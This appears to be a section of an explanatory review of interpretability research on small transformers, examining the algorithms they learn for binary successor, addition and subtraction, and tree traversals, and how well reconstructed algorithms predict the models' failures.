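| Computes each digit from the input alone | `X0 X1 X0 X1 01` | 26 |

In about 93.15% of cases, the model copied all the remaining tokens correctly, as in the first row. In the other cases, it began writing `X1`s but made a mistake after a few tokens.

This is good evidence that an `X1` in the output switches the model to copying. It is also evidence against the XOR-AND formula as a description of this model, because that formula uses only the input and would produce the second row.

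This experiment is much weaker evidence against recursion. In the recursive definition, the function writes `X1` when it stops calling itself, then copies the rest. A model that made one call per token, and used its own output to tell whether the calls had ended, would also respond to a planted `X1` by copying. Yet Zhang and colleagues firmly reject recursion when discussing this experiment. They also cite the attention maps, but those only show the recursion head attending to earlier `X1`s, which such a model would also need to do.

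### The algorithm for natural order

Zhang and colleagues wrote pseudocode for each order based on these experiments. The natural-order algorithm uses two positions that the encoder finds. The version below numbers positions from the first digit, excluding padding.

```
turn = position of the last X0 in the input
last = position of the last digit in the input

for i = 1 to last:
    if i < turn:         write input[i]
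    else if i = turn:    write X1
    else:                write X0
write the end token
```

For 1011, or `01 X0 X1 X1`, the last `X0` is in second place, so `turn` is 2 and `last` is 4:

| Position | Input | Which case applies | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `01` | before `turn`, so copy | `01` |
| 2 | `X0` | at `turn` | `X1` |
| 3 | `X1` | after `turn` | `X0` |
| 4 | `X1` | after `turn` | `X0` |

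The output is 1100, or twelve. The algorithm also explains the effects of the perturbations. Flipping a written token changes neither `turn` nor `last`, so the model recovers. Altering the position codes makes the decoder act as if it had reached `turn` or `last` too soon.

The printed pseudocode differs slightly. It treats even numbers as a separate case and writes `X1` at their last position. This case is unnecessary if `turn` is defined as the position of the last `X0`, because the last `X0` in an even number is its last digit. The 2023 version also lacks an "else" before the instruction to write `X0`. Followed literally, it would choose `X1` at the turn and then overwrite it with `X0`, changing 1011 to 1000. The 2024 version includes the "else".

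Almost all the difficulty of adding one is in the first line of the pseudocode, which finds `turn`. The rest is copying and filling in. The first line calls an encoder function, `recognizeImportantPositions`, which is a primitive in the terminology of abstract state machines, so the pseudocode does not specify how it works.

The architecture is a better reason than the perturbations to think that this model does not make its calls one after another. The second digit of the output can depend on a carry that starts at the far end of the number. If the input has no padding, the network has only its two encoder layers and two passes through the decoder to compute that digit, which is too few for fifteen sequential calls. The encoder must find the boundary in a more parallel way, as attention could by comparing many positions at once.

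A number made entirely of ones contains no `X0`, so `turn` has no value. The next section describes what the models do with such numbers.

### The algorithm for reverse order

In reverse order, the model needs a single position from the input, along with a check on its own output:

```
turn = position of the first X0 in the input

for i = 1 to length of input:
    if the output already contains X1:    write input[i]
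    else if i = turn:                     write X1
    else:                                 write X0
write the end token
```

In this order 1011 is `X1 X1 X0 01`, and `turn` is 3:

| Position | Input | X1 in the output so far? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `X1` | no | `X0` |
| 2 | `X1` | no | `X0` |
| 3 | `X0` | no, but this is `turn` | `X1` |
| 4 | `01` | yes, so copy | `01` |

The result is `X0 X0 X1 01`, which is again twelve.

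This time the missing "else" is in the 2024 version, and the 2023 version is right. Without the "else", the algorithm replaces its only `X1` with an `X0`, so it never finds an `X1` in its output, never starts copying, and writes only `X0`s. Neither version has a rule for the end token. Both run until they reach a maximum length, so the stopping rule above is an addition. The name `findFirstX1` is also confusing, because the function takes the input, and the first `X1` in the input for 1011 is the first token. Judging by the description in the text, the function must return the place where the first `X1` of the output should go.

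The planted `X1` supports the first case in this loop, the switch to copying. It gives no support to the idea that the model works out `turn` in advance. Consider a simpler loop:

```
for i = 1 to length of input:
    if the output already contains X1:    write input[i]
    else:                                 write the opposite of input[i]
```

The simpler loop gives the same answers as the reconstructed algorithm, except on numbers made entirely of ones. Both also respond to a planted `X1` by copying. The loop doesn't have to locate the first `X0`, because it handles each digit as it comes. It is very close to the recursive definition, with one pass through the decoder for each call.

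The scatter plots don't settle the matter, because Zhang and colleagues present them as evidence about natural order. The encoder may mark the boundary for reverse order too. If so, one could test whether the decoder uses the mark by moving it within the encoder's output without changing the digits. The first `X1` should move if the decoder follows the reconstructed algorithm, and stay where it was if the decoder follows the simpler loop. Neither paper includes this test, because the perturbations in both are all on the decoder's side.

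### Learning rate and recursion depth

The reconstructed natural-order algorithm describes models trained at a fairly high learning rate. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Zhang and colleagues followed the schedule of the original transformer, multiplied by a constant *C*:

α = *C* · *d*^(−1/2) · min(*s*^(−1/2), *s* · *S*_w^(−3/2))

Here *d* is the width of the model, *s* is the number of training steps so far, and *S*_w is the length of a warm-up period. The rate rises in a straight line during the warm-up and then falls with the square root of the number of steps. Changing *C* scales the whole curve. (Both papers print the power of *d* as +1/2, but the original schedule has −1/2.)

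In natural order, a clear recursion head appeared when *C* was close to 1 and disappeared when the learning rate was small. In between, one head gradually specialised as the rate increased. The low-rate models also followed the reconstructed algorithm less reliably. Swapping position codes produced the expected early ending or early stop in a smaller share of long sequences.

Zhang and colleagues then limited the recursion depth of the training examples to three in the main experiment, and also trained models with a limit of six. With a limit of three, the training set could include 1011, which needs three calls, but not 10111, which needs four. This limit removes only about an eighth of the numbers up to *n*.

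| Digit order | Learning rate | Effect of limiting the depth |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | *C* = 1 | test accuracy drops |
| Natural | *C* = 0.1 | test accuracy drops more steeply |
| Reverse | *C* = 1 or 0.1 | no severe effect |

The low-rate model in natural order was still almost perfect on its training data, so training accuracy did not indicate that the model would do so much worse on deeper examples.

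The algorithms may explain why the order matters. In reverse order, the model only has to check at each step whether the output contains an `X1` and decide what to do with the current digit. These decisions are the same on the tenth call as on the second, so shallow examples contain most of what a model has to learn. In natural order, shallow examples only have `turn` within a few places of the end, so a model trained on them could learn to search just those places and still fit all its training data. This explanation is a guess, but it is consistent with a broader finding by Zhang and colleagues, who report that reverse order is easier to learn for both their small models and pretrained ones.

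In their 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the model appeared to learn different algorithms at different learning rates. In their 2024 paper, they wrote instead that the learning rate affects how precisely a model carries out its algorithm. The later description is safer, because a missing recursion head and a weaker response to perturbation could mean either that the low-rate model has a different algorithm or that it has a less reliable form of the same one, spread over several heads. Showing that the algorithm is different would require reconstructing it, and neither paper gives separate pseudocode for the low-rate models.

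### Probing for a recursive condition

The last group of experiments tested directly for the condition that decides whether to make another recursive call, because a network with no trace of it could hardly be using it. For the successor, the condition is whether the current number, written in reverse order, starts with `X1`, which means it is odd and greater than one. (Both papers describe this as matching on the most significant bit, but the function matches on the least significant.)

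Zhang and colleagues looked for information about recursion in the encoder using probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's internal activations. For each input, they averaged the encoder's output over the whole sequence and trained linear classifiers on the result. One predicted whether the input needed a recursive call, and another predicted how many reduction steps it needed.

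They also trained probes on single tokens, which had to give the recursion depth at that token. Some of these used the encoder's output and others the output of the last decoder layer. The accuracies on test data were as follows:

| Model | Is recursion needed? | Depth of the whole input | Depth at a token, from the encoder | Depth at a token, from the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, *C* = 1 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
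| Natural, *C* = 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Reverse, *C* = 1 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Reverse, *C* = 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

An accuracy of 0.51 on a yes-or-no question is close to chance, and even the best result, 0.66, is poor. The probes for the depth of the whole input also did badly on their training data, with accuracies of 0.20 to 0.22. Zhang and colleagues based their cautious 2023 conclusion on these results. In 2024, they concluded that transformers do not strictly follow the state transitions of a recursive machine.

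The encoder's output must contain, in some form, the information that the yes-or-no probe failed to find. Whether a number is odd or even determines the last binary digit of its successor, and the models nearly always get that digit right, even though the decoder receives information about the input only through the encoder. Averaging is a likely reason for the probe's failure, because it blends the one digit that matters with all the others and discards most of the information about where each digit was. A probe on the vector for the least significant digit would have been a fairer test.

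The results for depth are hard to interpret because neither paper gives the mix of depths in its test examples or the accuracy that guessing would achieve. Half of ordinary numbers need only one call, so a probe that always predicted "one" would score about 0.5 on them. The reported accuracies of 0.13 and 0.14 imply that the test examples had a different mix.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the encoder's vectors for single tokens contain no positional information, but in the table, the natural-order model with *C* = 0.1 scores 0.52 on this test, about twice as high as the other three. The same model has an identical pair of scores, 0.62 in training and 0.52 in testing, on the question of whether recursion is needed. This could be a coincidence or a copying error. If the 0.52 is correct, their conclusion about the encoder does not hold for that model.

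The probing results for the decoder fit the reconstructed algorithms fairly well. In natural order, the depth at a digit in the carry's path depends on its distance from the end of the number. A decoder that has its own position and the value of `last` can compute the depth from their difference, without counting calls. The 2023 version calls what the probe found "positional information", while the 2024 version calls it information about the current depth. In reverse order, the algorithm depends only on whether an `X1` has appeared, and the probes found less information about depth.

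## Predicting failures from a reconstructed algorithm

An accurate account of a network should let us predict its wrong answers as well as its right ones. The algorithm that Zhang and colleagues reconstructed for natural order looks for the last `X0` in the input, but a number made entirely of ones, such as seven, has no `X0`. Their natural-order models failed on every such number. In the abstract of their 2023 paper, they report correctly predicting 91% of failures, but those predictions relied partly on the algorithm and partly on what they learned from examining the errors.

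### What a prediction can cover

A prediction may only identify which inputs a network will get wrong, or it may also specify the wrong answers the network will give. If the correct output for seven is eight, any other output confirms a prediction that the network will fail on seven. A prediction that the network will output four is much riskier, and so more impressive if it comes true.

A list of predicted failures can be scored on both the share of its predictions that come true and the share of the network's actual failures that it includes. Predicting failure on every input would catch all the failures, but most of the predictions would be false.

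A researcher who has already seen a network's errors can choose an explanation that fits them. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that explanations of a network's internals should predict failures before they appear in its outputs.

An account can also match nearly all of a network's right answers and still miss most of its errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026; the first author is a different Zhang) tested circuits, small subsets of a network's parts proposed as the mechanism for a task. In one task, the language model GPT-2 small had to choose which of two names completes a sentence. When everything outside each circuit was replaced with average activations, the circuits made the same choice as the full model on at least 97.3% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those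 it got wrong. Adding 63 omitted pieces to one circuit raised its match on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts and barely changed its match on right answers, so the original circuit had left out much of what caused the mistakes.

Some predictions are only statistical. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) treats certain carry errors in large language models as coin flips with a fixed probability, which predicts how often such errors occur but not which sums will go wrong.

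### How seven becomes four

In natural order, seven is `01 X1 X1` and its successor is `01 X0 X0 X0`. The models typically stop one `X0` short and write four. With three padding tokens in front, the positions are:

```
position          1    2    3    4    5    6    7
input             pad  pad  pad  01   X1   X1
correct output    pad  pad  pad  01   X0   X0   X0
typical output    pad  pad  pad  01   X0   X0
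```

According to Zhang and colleagues, the model applies its usual procedure to seven. The position just before the run of ones, where it would normally write `X1`, is position 3, in the padding. The first digit could then be either `X1` or `01`. The model writes `01`, adds `X0`s up to the last position of the input, and stops.

The same mistake halves the right answer at every length. A number written as *k* ones in binary equals 2^*k* − 1, so its successor is 2^*k*, but the short output is 2^(*k*−1). For example, the output is 8 instead of 16 for an input of 15, and 512 instead of 1,024 for an input of 1,023.

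The failure follows from the algorithm in the previous section, where the model stops at the position of the input's last digit and so never produces an output longer than its input. The successor of an all-ones number always needs an extra token, so the algorithm must get it wrong, whatever the value of `turn`. This depends on the stopping rule, however. In Zhang and colleagues' verbal description of the algorithm, the model computes "the total number of bits required", and a model that did this correctly would leave room for the extra digit.

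The first digit does not follow from the algorithm. If we set `turn` to position 3 and apply the rules literally, the model would write `X1` over the last padding token and then three `X0`s. That gives the right number of digits, but with `X1` in place of `01`. Zhang and colleagues say they learned what the models do instead from observation.

| Feature of the failure | Does the algorithm imply it? |
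|---|---|
| Every all-ones number comes out wrong | yes, if the model stops at the input's last position |
| The output has the same total length as the input | yes, on the same condition |
| The first digit is `01`, which makes the number one `X0` short | no, the researchers observed it |

Neither paper describes a forecast made before anyone had seen the errors. In the 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues first report noticing that the models fail near the greatest possible depth, then say that their analysis lets them predict this. By "predict" they seem to mean that the failure can be derived from the algorithm. Deriving a known failure is a weaker achievement than forecasting one, but it is still useful because the evidence for the algorithm came from perturbing the model's output, not from a list of its errors.

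### What the 91% counts

The two headline percentages have different denominators. The 100% is the share of all-ones numbers that the natural-order models got wrong. For models trained with the learning-rate factor *C* at 1, 91% of all failures were outputs with one `X0` too few. The 2023 paper's abstract describes this as correctly predicting 91% of failure cases, and its introduction gives the figure as "up to 91%". The 2024 abstract omits the figure, but the body of that paper includes it.

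Calculating a figure like 91% requires collecting the failures and sorting them by type of mistake. The figure is therefore the share of observed errors that the explanation covers, not a success rate for predictions made in advance.

The figure also depends on the mix of test examples. For example, 17-bit numbers need from 1 to 17 calls, but only one of the 65,536, the number made entirely of ones, needs all 17. Suppose a model fails on this number and on 0.6% of the numbers at each smaller depth. The all-ones number then accounts for about 91% of the failures in a test that weights each depth equally, but only about 0.25% in a random sample of 17-bit numbers.

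Zhang and colleagues averaged accuracy over samples of every possible depth within a length range. This is sensible for a study of recursion, but it gives deep recursion far more weight than random sampling would, so we should not expect the 91% figure for errors on their tests to hold for numbers drawn at random.

### What the reverse-order algorithm predicts

The reconstructed algorithm for reverse order starts copying only after it writes an `X1`. The successor of an all-ones number contains no `X1`, so the algorithm never starts copying and never writes the final `01`. As printed, it produces `X0`s until it reaches the maximum length. With the stopping rule added in the previous section, it turns seven into `X0 X0 X0`, which is not a number in this notation.

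The reverse-order algorithm would therefore also fail on every all-ones number, with a much stranger output. The evidence that models fail this way is weaker. Zhang and colleagues say that the models tended to fail at the greatest depths in both orders, but in 2024 they add that this happened especially in natural order. The 100% figure is for natural order only. Any reverse-order model that gives the right successor for seven must have a base-case rule that the reconstruction lacks.

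Neither algorithm explains the second family of edge cases, which are numbers written as 10 followed by ones, such as 1011 and 10111. Their recursion ends with the step that turns `S X0 01` into `X1 01`, one call short of the greatest depth for their length. Zhang and colleagues identified this family from their experiments, but these numbers contain an `X0`, and both reconstructed algorithms handle them correctly. The previous section's worked example, in which 1011 becomes 1100, belongs to this family.

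A much simpler rule covers both families: the models do worst at the recursion depths with the fewest training examples. Anyone could apply this rule without looking inside a network, and it predicts which inputs fail at least as well as the reconstruction does. Of the two, only the reconstruction explains why the output for an all-ones number fails to grow by a token.

### Rare cases and how to repair them

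Only 17 numbers in the largest training set are all ones, and the second family has 16 more, ranging from 2 to 98,303. A model that failed on both families and got everything else right would still score 99.975%.

More data of the same kind makes these cases a smaller share of the training set, because doubling the range of training numbers adds just one number to each family while doubling the number of other examples. Random testing is also unlikely to find them, because a random 30-bit number has about one chance in 537 million of being all ones. In their repair experiments, Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the edge cases separately from a random set of numbers with 18 to 41 bits.

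A tester can suspect that a model will fail on all-ones numbers without understanding the algorithm it has learned. The definition of the successor function has a separate rule for `01`, and only all-ones numbers reach it, so a programmer testing ordinary code would try them first. The paper's claim that no one can identify these edge cases beforehand without understanding the learned algorithm is therefore too strong, although knowing that a model will fail on them takes more evidence.

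Zhang and colleagues tried two repairs, each with an adjustable factor *k* for each family. In one, they put *k* copies of each edge case in the training data. In the other, they left the data alone and multiplied the gradient from an edge case by *k* whenever one came up. (The gradient is the quantity that determines how a training step changes the parameters.)

Duplicating the edge cases helped considerably in both digit orders and had little effect on other numbers. The test groups contained only edge cases that were missing from the training data, so memorising the duplicated answers can't explain the improvement. Zhang and colleagues still call this a partial fix. Increasing the gradients made the models worse on ordinary numbers.

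The difference is a little surprising, because both methods multiply an edge case's total weight by the same factor over a full pass through the data. Duplication spreads that weight over many training steps, each mixed with ordinary examples, while the other method concentrates it in a few steps. The large changes to the model in those steps may disrupt what it has learned about other numbers, though this is a guess.

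The same small transformer can do better on all-ones numbers when duplication puts more of them in its training data, so neither the models' size nor their design made the original failures unavoidable.

### The carry that gets lost in addition

Adding one is a special case of addition, and carries in addition correspond to the recursive call. In the school method, a column that sums to ten or more produces a carry into the column on its left. A column that sums to nine produces a carry only if it receives one. A run of columns that sum to nine therefore passes a carry along, as a run of `X1`s does in the successor function.

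Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads on five-digit addition. The model writes the answer in natural order, starting with the most significant digit. The answer is padded with leading zeros to a fixed length, so it never needs an extra digit, as the successor function's output sometimes does.

For a digit in the middle of the answer, Quirke and Barez reconstructed this procedure:

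- One head adds the two digits in the same column and ignores any carry.
- Another head looks one column to the right and finds whether it sums to ten or more, to nine, or to less.
- The remaining head looks two columns to the right and finds whether that column produces a carry.
- The feed-forward network after the heads combines the three results into a digit.

There are 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations. Quirke and Barez think the feed-forward network stores an answer for each, but they did not confirm this by experiment. When they disabled the head that adds the digits, the average loss (a measure of error) on sums without carries rose from 0.05 to 3.7. Disabling either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08.

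Since no head attends more than two columns away, the procedure fails when a carry has to pass through two columns that each sum to nine. Quirke and Barez say they predicted this failure by analysis and then confirmed it by experiment, which makes it a clearer case of prediction than the all-ones numbers. The model had low loss on sums such as 45 + 55, where the carry passes through one such column, and high loss on sums such as 445 + 555, where it passes through two.

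The exact wrong answers are harder to account for. In a follow-up paper first posted in 2024 and revised in 2026, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, report that the one-layer model gives 0901 for 555 + 446, when the right answer is 1001. They describe the earlier model as using only carries that a single column produces by itself. Working the sums by hand gives different results for this description and for the original procedure:

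| Sum | Right answer | Looking one column back | Looking two columns back | What the papers report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 + 55 | 0100 | 0000 | 0100 | low loss |
| 555 + 446 | 1001 | 0901 | 0001 | 0901 |

Checking one column back reproduces the reported error but fails on a sum that the model handles well. Checking two columns back gets that sum right but does not reproduce the error. Both procedures correctly predict that the model will get 555 + 446 wrong. The model may use the more distant column for some combinations of digits but not others, which the three-part description would not show.

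### Why the one-layer model fails

Quirke and Barez attributed the failure to the model's left-to-right procedure, and also suggested that such a small model lacks the resources for rare carries. The follow-up supports the second explanation, because two-layer transformers write their answers in the same order and handle long carries almost perfectly. The original paper predicted the failure correctly, but part of its reasoning was wrong.

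Quirke and colleagues report that adding more long carries to the one-layer model's training data made it learn faster but did not lower its final loss, and that extra attention heads did not help either. The smallest design that made a large difference had two layers and three heads. For the successor models, extra copies of the rare cases were enough to fix the failures. A failure can therefore come from rare training cases, which more examples can fix, or from a network too small for the procedure, which has to be made larger.

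*Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) found the same difference on three-digit sums, where two-layer models reached perfect accuracy and one-layer models never did. In the two-layer models, the first layer adds the digits in each column and separates sums of ten or more from smaller ones. Attention in the second layer finds the columns that receive a carry, and the last feed-forward network adds the carried one.

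If this account is right and the last feed-forward network only adds carries, removing it should make a digit exactly one too low wherever a carry arrives and leave the other digits unchanged. Kruthoff removed it from six models. In sums with a carry only into the first digit, that digit was right 14% of the time and one too low the other 86%. The second and third digits were still right in at least 96% of cases.

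### A carry with three values

Quirke and colleagues trained 46 models on addition, subtraction or both, with numbers of 5 to 15 digits. They looked for the cases that early models got wrong and added more of them to the training data. They enriched 60% of the data, changing digits so that more columns summed to nine. They also added more subtractions with negative answers and more subtractions of a number from itself, because an early model had answered those with minus zero.

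The algorithm they reconstructed from the accurate models gives each column one of three values:

- 1 if the column sums to ten or more, so that it certainly produces a carry.
- 0 if it sums to eight or less, so that it certainly does not.
- U, for uncertain, if it sums to nine.

Nothing can arrive from the right of the units column, so a sum of nine there counts as 0. (The printed definition gives the units column a 0 whatever its sum, which would lose the carry in the example below.) A second rule combines the value *X* of a column with the value *Y* of what lies to its right:

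TriAdd(*X*, *Y*) = *Y* if *X* is U, and *X* otherwise

For 555 + 446, the hundreds and tens columns are both U and the units column is 1. The carry out of the hundreds column is TriAdd(TriAdd(U, U), 1) = TriAdd(U, 1) = 1. The whole sum goes as follows:

| Column | Sum of digits | Value | Carry in | Answer digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hundreds | 9 | U | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| tens | 9 | U | 1 | 0 | 1 |
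| units | 11 | 1 | none | 1 | 1 |

The last carry out becomes the leading digit, which makes 1001.

In effect, the addition algorithm looks to the right for the nearest column that does not sum to nine and uses its value. The natural-order successor algorithm also searches for a digit where the carry stops, and it fails when there is none. In addition, the search always ends because the units column's value is always 0 or 1. The addition algorithm is therefore a shortcut that is exact at every length. Quirke and colleagues ran it as an ordinary program on a million sums without an error.

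### How well the models follow it

Of the 46 models, 29 made fewer than ten errors per million questions on each operation they had learned:

| Trained on | Models | Fewer than ten errors per million |
|---|---|---|
| addition | 16 | 13 |
| subtraction | 7 | 2 |
| both | 23 | 14 |

Subtraction is harder partly because a negative answer changes every digit. The algorithm uses borrows instead of carries. A column needs a borrow if its upper digit is smaller than its lower one, does not if it is larger, and may need one if the two are equal. A borrow out of the leftmost column means that the answer is negative, and the model then has to subtract the upper number from the lower one. Training on subtraction alone was also unreliable. Two six-digit models that differed only in their random starting point made 2 and 3,889 errors per million.

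Quirke and colleagues searched the accurate models for parts that perform each step of the algorithm, and checked those parts by disabling them. They found every step in all 27 accurate models that do addition, although different models used different heads for the same step. They then studied four models in more detail, two trained on addition and two on both operations.

The most important test was activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run into another. When the researchers changed only the carry that should decide a digit, only that digit changed. Copying activations from a question with the same carry did not change the digit. When they gradually moved the carry signal from one value to the other, the answer switched abruptly, as it should if the model treats the carry as either present or absent.

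The timing fitted the algorithm less well. The algorithm settles all the carries by the time it reaches the equals sign, but the settled carry became readable in the models only while they were writing the answer, after a delay of two tokens for numbers of five or six digits and three tokens for eight. Quirke and colleagues also could not show that any single head picks out the column that decides a carry.

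The researchers also tested whether the parts they had found were enough by themselves. In a five-digit addition model, they kept those 48 of the 152 parts and replaced the outputs of the rest with averages. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, but it retained none when they kept 48 random parts instead. In a harsher test, they replaced the other outputs with values from different questions, and the model retained 62%.

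The models trained on both operations did almost as well on addition, but much worse on subtraction:

| Share of accuracy retained | Six digits | Eight digits |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 89% | 92% |
| Subtraction, positive answer | about 50% | 19% |
| Subtraction, negative answer | about 37% | 66% |

The map of the network was missing some heads in the last layer that carry the borrow to the answer. The original search had overlooked them because disabling any one of them had little effect when others did the same job. Restoring about ten of these parts brought subtraction back to at least 94%, while adding the same number of random parts hardly helped. This is good evidence for the corrected map, but the researchers corrected it after seeing the shortfall, and they tested one trained model of each kind.

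An exact algorithm cannot predict any of a model's remaining errors. The accurate models still make up to nine mistakes per million on an operation, and 17 of the 46 models make more. Some of these errors may come from heuristics outside the algorithm. For example, a model trained on both operations predicts the sign of a subtraction from the first digit of the question, since an 8 or 9 there makes a positive answer more likely. Quirke and colleagues note that this prediction is sometimes wrong and makes very low loss harder to reach.

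### Sums longer than the training examples

A network that implements an algorithm may be reliable only at the lengths it was trained on, even if the algorithm is exact at every length. Kruthoff trained two-layer models on three-digit sums, with room in the input for longer ones, and they got 10% to 15% of six-digit sums right. Adding just 100 six-digit sums to the training data made them nearly perfect at that length.

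*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) studies small models trained on every two-digit sum. This training covers all 200 cases of two digits with or without an incoming carry, so three-digit sums contain no new arithmetic, but the models still fail on them. They can fail even on the small numbers they were trained on when the layout changes. One problem is the hundreds digit, which can only be 0 or 1 in a sum of two-digit numbers. The models learn to use that position as a marker for a carry, but a three-digit sum requires them to add digits there.

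## Tree traversals: what is learned and what is not

A tree traversal has to process two subtrees at every branch, while addition passes a carry along a single line of digits. Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers on two traversals, and the models learned preorder but failed completely at inorder.

The training set contained 20,000 random binary trees of depths 5 and 6. The test set contained 1,000 more, 500 of each depth, with shapes that did not occur in training. The encoder and decoder each had two layers and two heads, as in the successor models, but used vectors of 256 numbers, twice as many. Both papers plot the accuracies but don't give exact figures.

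Memorising shapes could not have helped much, because there are 457,653 shapes of depth 5 and about 210 billion of depth 6 (counting a single node as depth 1). However, the test trees were no deeper than the training trees, so the inorder models failed at depths they had been trained on.

### Why preorder is easy and inorder is not

Take a tree with six nodes:

```
        a
      /   \
     b     e
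    / \   /
   c   d f
```

In the papers' notation, it becomes this string:

```
a ( b ( c LEAF LEAF ) ( d LEAF LEAF ) ) ( e ( f LEAF LEAF ) LEAF )
```

The values are already in preorder, so the shortcut of deleting every bracket and every `LEAF` gives the right answer, `a b c d e f`.

The attention maps suggest that the models use it. In the first decoder layer, cross-attention falls on node values in general, not on the brackets and leaf symbols. In the second layer, it concentrates on the next value to copy.

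The inorder traversal of the same tree is `c b d a f e`. No deletion rule can produce this, because deleting tokens doesn't reorder the rest, and `a` comes first in the string but fourth in the output. A fixed rearrangement wouldn't work either, because the 132 binary trees with six nodes all have different inorder traversals when each is labeled so that its preorder traversal is `a b c d e f`. The strings for these trees differ only in their brackets and leaf symbols, which the preorder shortcut deletes.

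After each output, the model has to find the next value somewhere else in the string:

| Just written | Next value | Where it is in the tree | Move along the values in the string |
|---|---|---|---|
| `c` | `b` | one level up | 1 back |
| `b` | `d` | start of the right subtree | 2 forward |
| `d` | `a` | two levels up | 3 back |
| `a` | `f` | leftmost node of the right subtree | 5 forward |
| `f` | `e` | one level up | 1 back |

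If the current node has a right subtree, the next node is the leftmost one in that subtree. Otherwise, it is the nearest ancestor that has the current node in its left subtree, which is why the step from `d` to `a` skips `b`. In a tree of depth 6, the move up to that ancestor can cover five levels.

### Traversing one step at a time

To find out where the difficulty lies, Zhang and colleagues also trained models to carry out only one, two or three reduction steps. Each step rewrites all the pending calls at once, and the symbol `UNROLL[` marks a subtree that still needs traversing. For the six-node tree, the inorder outputs would be:

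```
one step     UNROLL[ b ( c LEAF LEAF ) ( d LEAF LEAF ) ] a UNROLL[ e ( f LEAF LEAF ) LEAF ]
two steps    UNROLL[ c LEAF LEAF ] b UNROLL[ d LEAF LEAF ] a UNROLL[ f LEAF LEAF ] e
three steps  c b d a f e
```

Three steps finish this tree, but they would leave some subtrees untraversed in a tree of depth 5 or 6.

A model trained on a single step did well, but the same set-up failed on the whole inorder traversal. The training loss also settled higher when the model had to do more steps at once. This suggests that the models had trouble fitting the training data as well as handling new tree shapes.

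Preorder went the other way. The models learned the full traversal better than the partial ones. One preorder step on the six-node tree gives

```
a UNROLL[ b ( c LEAF LEAF ) ( d LEAF LEAF ) ] UNROLL[ e ( f LEAF LEAF ) LEAF ]
```

To write this, a model must locate the end of the subtree under `b`, which the deletion shortcut never requires. A model can therefore perform well on the whole preorder traversal but worse on its individual steps. This would be very odd for a recursive program, which produces the whole traversal by carrying out those steps.

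### Which heads matter

Zhang and colleagues divided the models' work into seven subtasks, each tied to a point in the output:

- starting to copy part of the input
- writing the root of the left subtree, in the middle of copying that subtree (inorder only)
- finishing the left subtree (inorder only)
- inserting the root of the whole tree
- inserting the marker for an untraversed subtree (partial traversals only)
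- resuming the copy after that marker (partial traversals only)
- ending the sequence

They then used activation patching to see which heads mattered at each point. They flipped an input token to change the model's answer, restored one head's original activation, and measured how far the output moved back towards the original answer.

| Type of attention | Effect of patching one head |
|---|---|
| Cross-attention | usually the largest |
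| Decoder self-attention | varies with the subtask, and grows as the output gets longer and the reductions deeper |
| Encoder self-attention | very small |

Cross-attention matters most because these tasks consist largely of copying tokens from the right place in the input. For inorder reductions, one of the two cross-attention heads in the first decoder layer attends ahead to brackets and leaf symbols, while the other moves through the input roughly in order. In the second layer, both heads focus on the token to copy.

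The result for the encoder is less certain. Zhang and colleagues patched one head at a time, and a head can seem unimportant when another does the same job, as Quirke and colleagues found with the heads that carry a borrow in subtraction. Zhang and colleagues also call their patching results suggestive and leave the full circuit for later work.

### Rules that count off brackets

From the patching results and attention maps, Zhang and colleagues reconstructed rules for the partial traversals. For two inorder steps, the model works like this:

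1. Write `UNROLL[`.
2. Skip past two opening brackets in the input and copy from there until the bracket closes.
3. Write `]`.
4. Write the value just before the bracket pair that has closed.
5. Copy the right subtree in the same way.

In the six-node tree, skipping two opening brackets leads to `c`. The model copies `c LEAF LEAF`, closes the marker, writes `b`, and goes on to `d`. In the 2023 paper's wording of the second rule, the model starts from the first node in brackets, which is `b`. That would be wrong here, so the later wording is better.

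Even the later rule picks the wrong node for some trees. If `b` had no left child, the string would begin `a ( b LEAF ( d LEAF LEAF ) )`, and skipping two opening brackets would lead to `d`, which belongs after `b`. Models that followed the rule literally would fail on every tree of this kind. Either the models do fail there or the reconstruction leaves out a case, and neither paper reports accuracy on such trees separately, which would help settle the question.

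With three steps, the model must also work out which of several parents to write next. Decoder self-attention then becomes important and focuses on the `UNROLL` phrases the model has already completed. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the start of such a phrase helps the model find the parent, because the parent comes just before that subtree in the input.

For partial preorder traversals, the model copies values without brackets until it reaches the required depth. When it writes `UNROLL[`, cross-attention falls on three brackets: the one before the node it has just written, the next opening bracket, and the one that closes the subtree it is about to copy. Leaf symbols belong only inside an `UNROLL` phrase, and the model seems to determine whether to write one by checking for an earlier `UNROLL[`. It is less clear what makes the model end the sequence.

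These rules depend on the number of steps, so a model that has learned to skip two brackets has not learned to skip three. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a regular grammar, which can handle a fixed number of levels with a separate pattern for each. They also found no module that could run as independent copies on the left and right subtrees, as Börger and Schewe's definition of recursion requires.

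Neither paper reconstructs what the failing models do on the full inorder traversal. The explanation for that failure is therefore a hypothesis about the task, and it has much less evidence than the account of the successor models.

### Does inorder traversal need a stack?

The 2023 paper's hypothesis is that sequence models have no clear shortcut for inorder traversal without a stack. By 2024, Zhang and colleagues had weakened this to "without stacks or more sophisticated architecture", by which they mean more layers or attention heads.

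A stack is enough, but the test trees don't require one. None is deeper than 6, so a model could have one rule for climbing one level, another for climbing two, and so on up to five. These rules would get every test tree right but fail on deeper trees.

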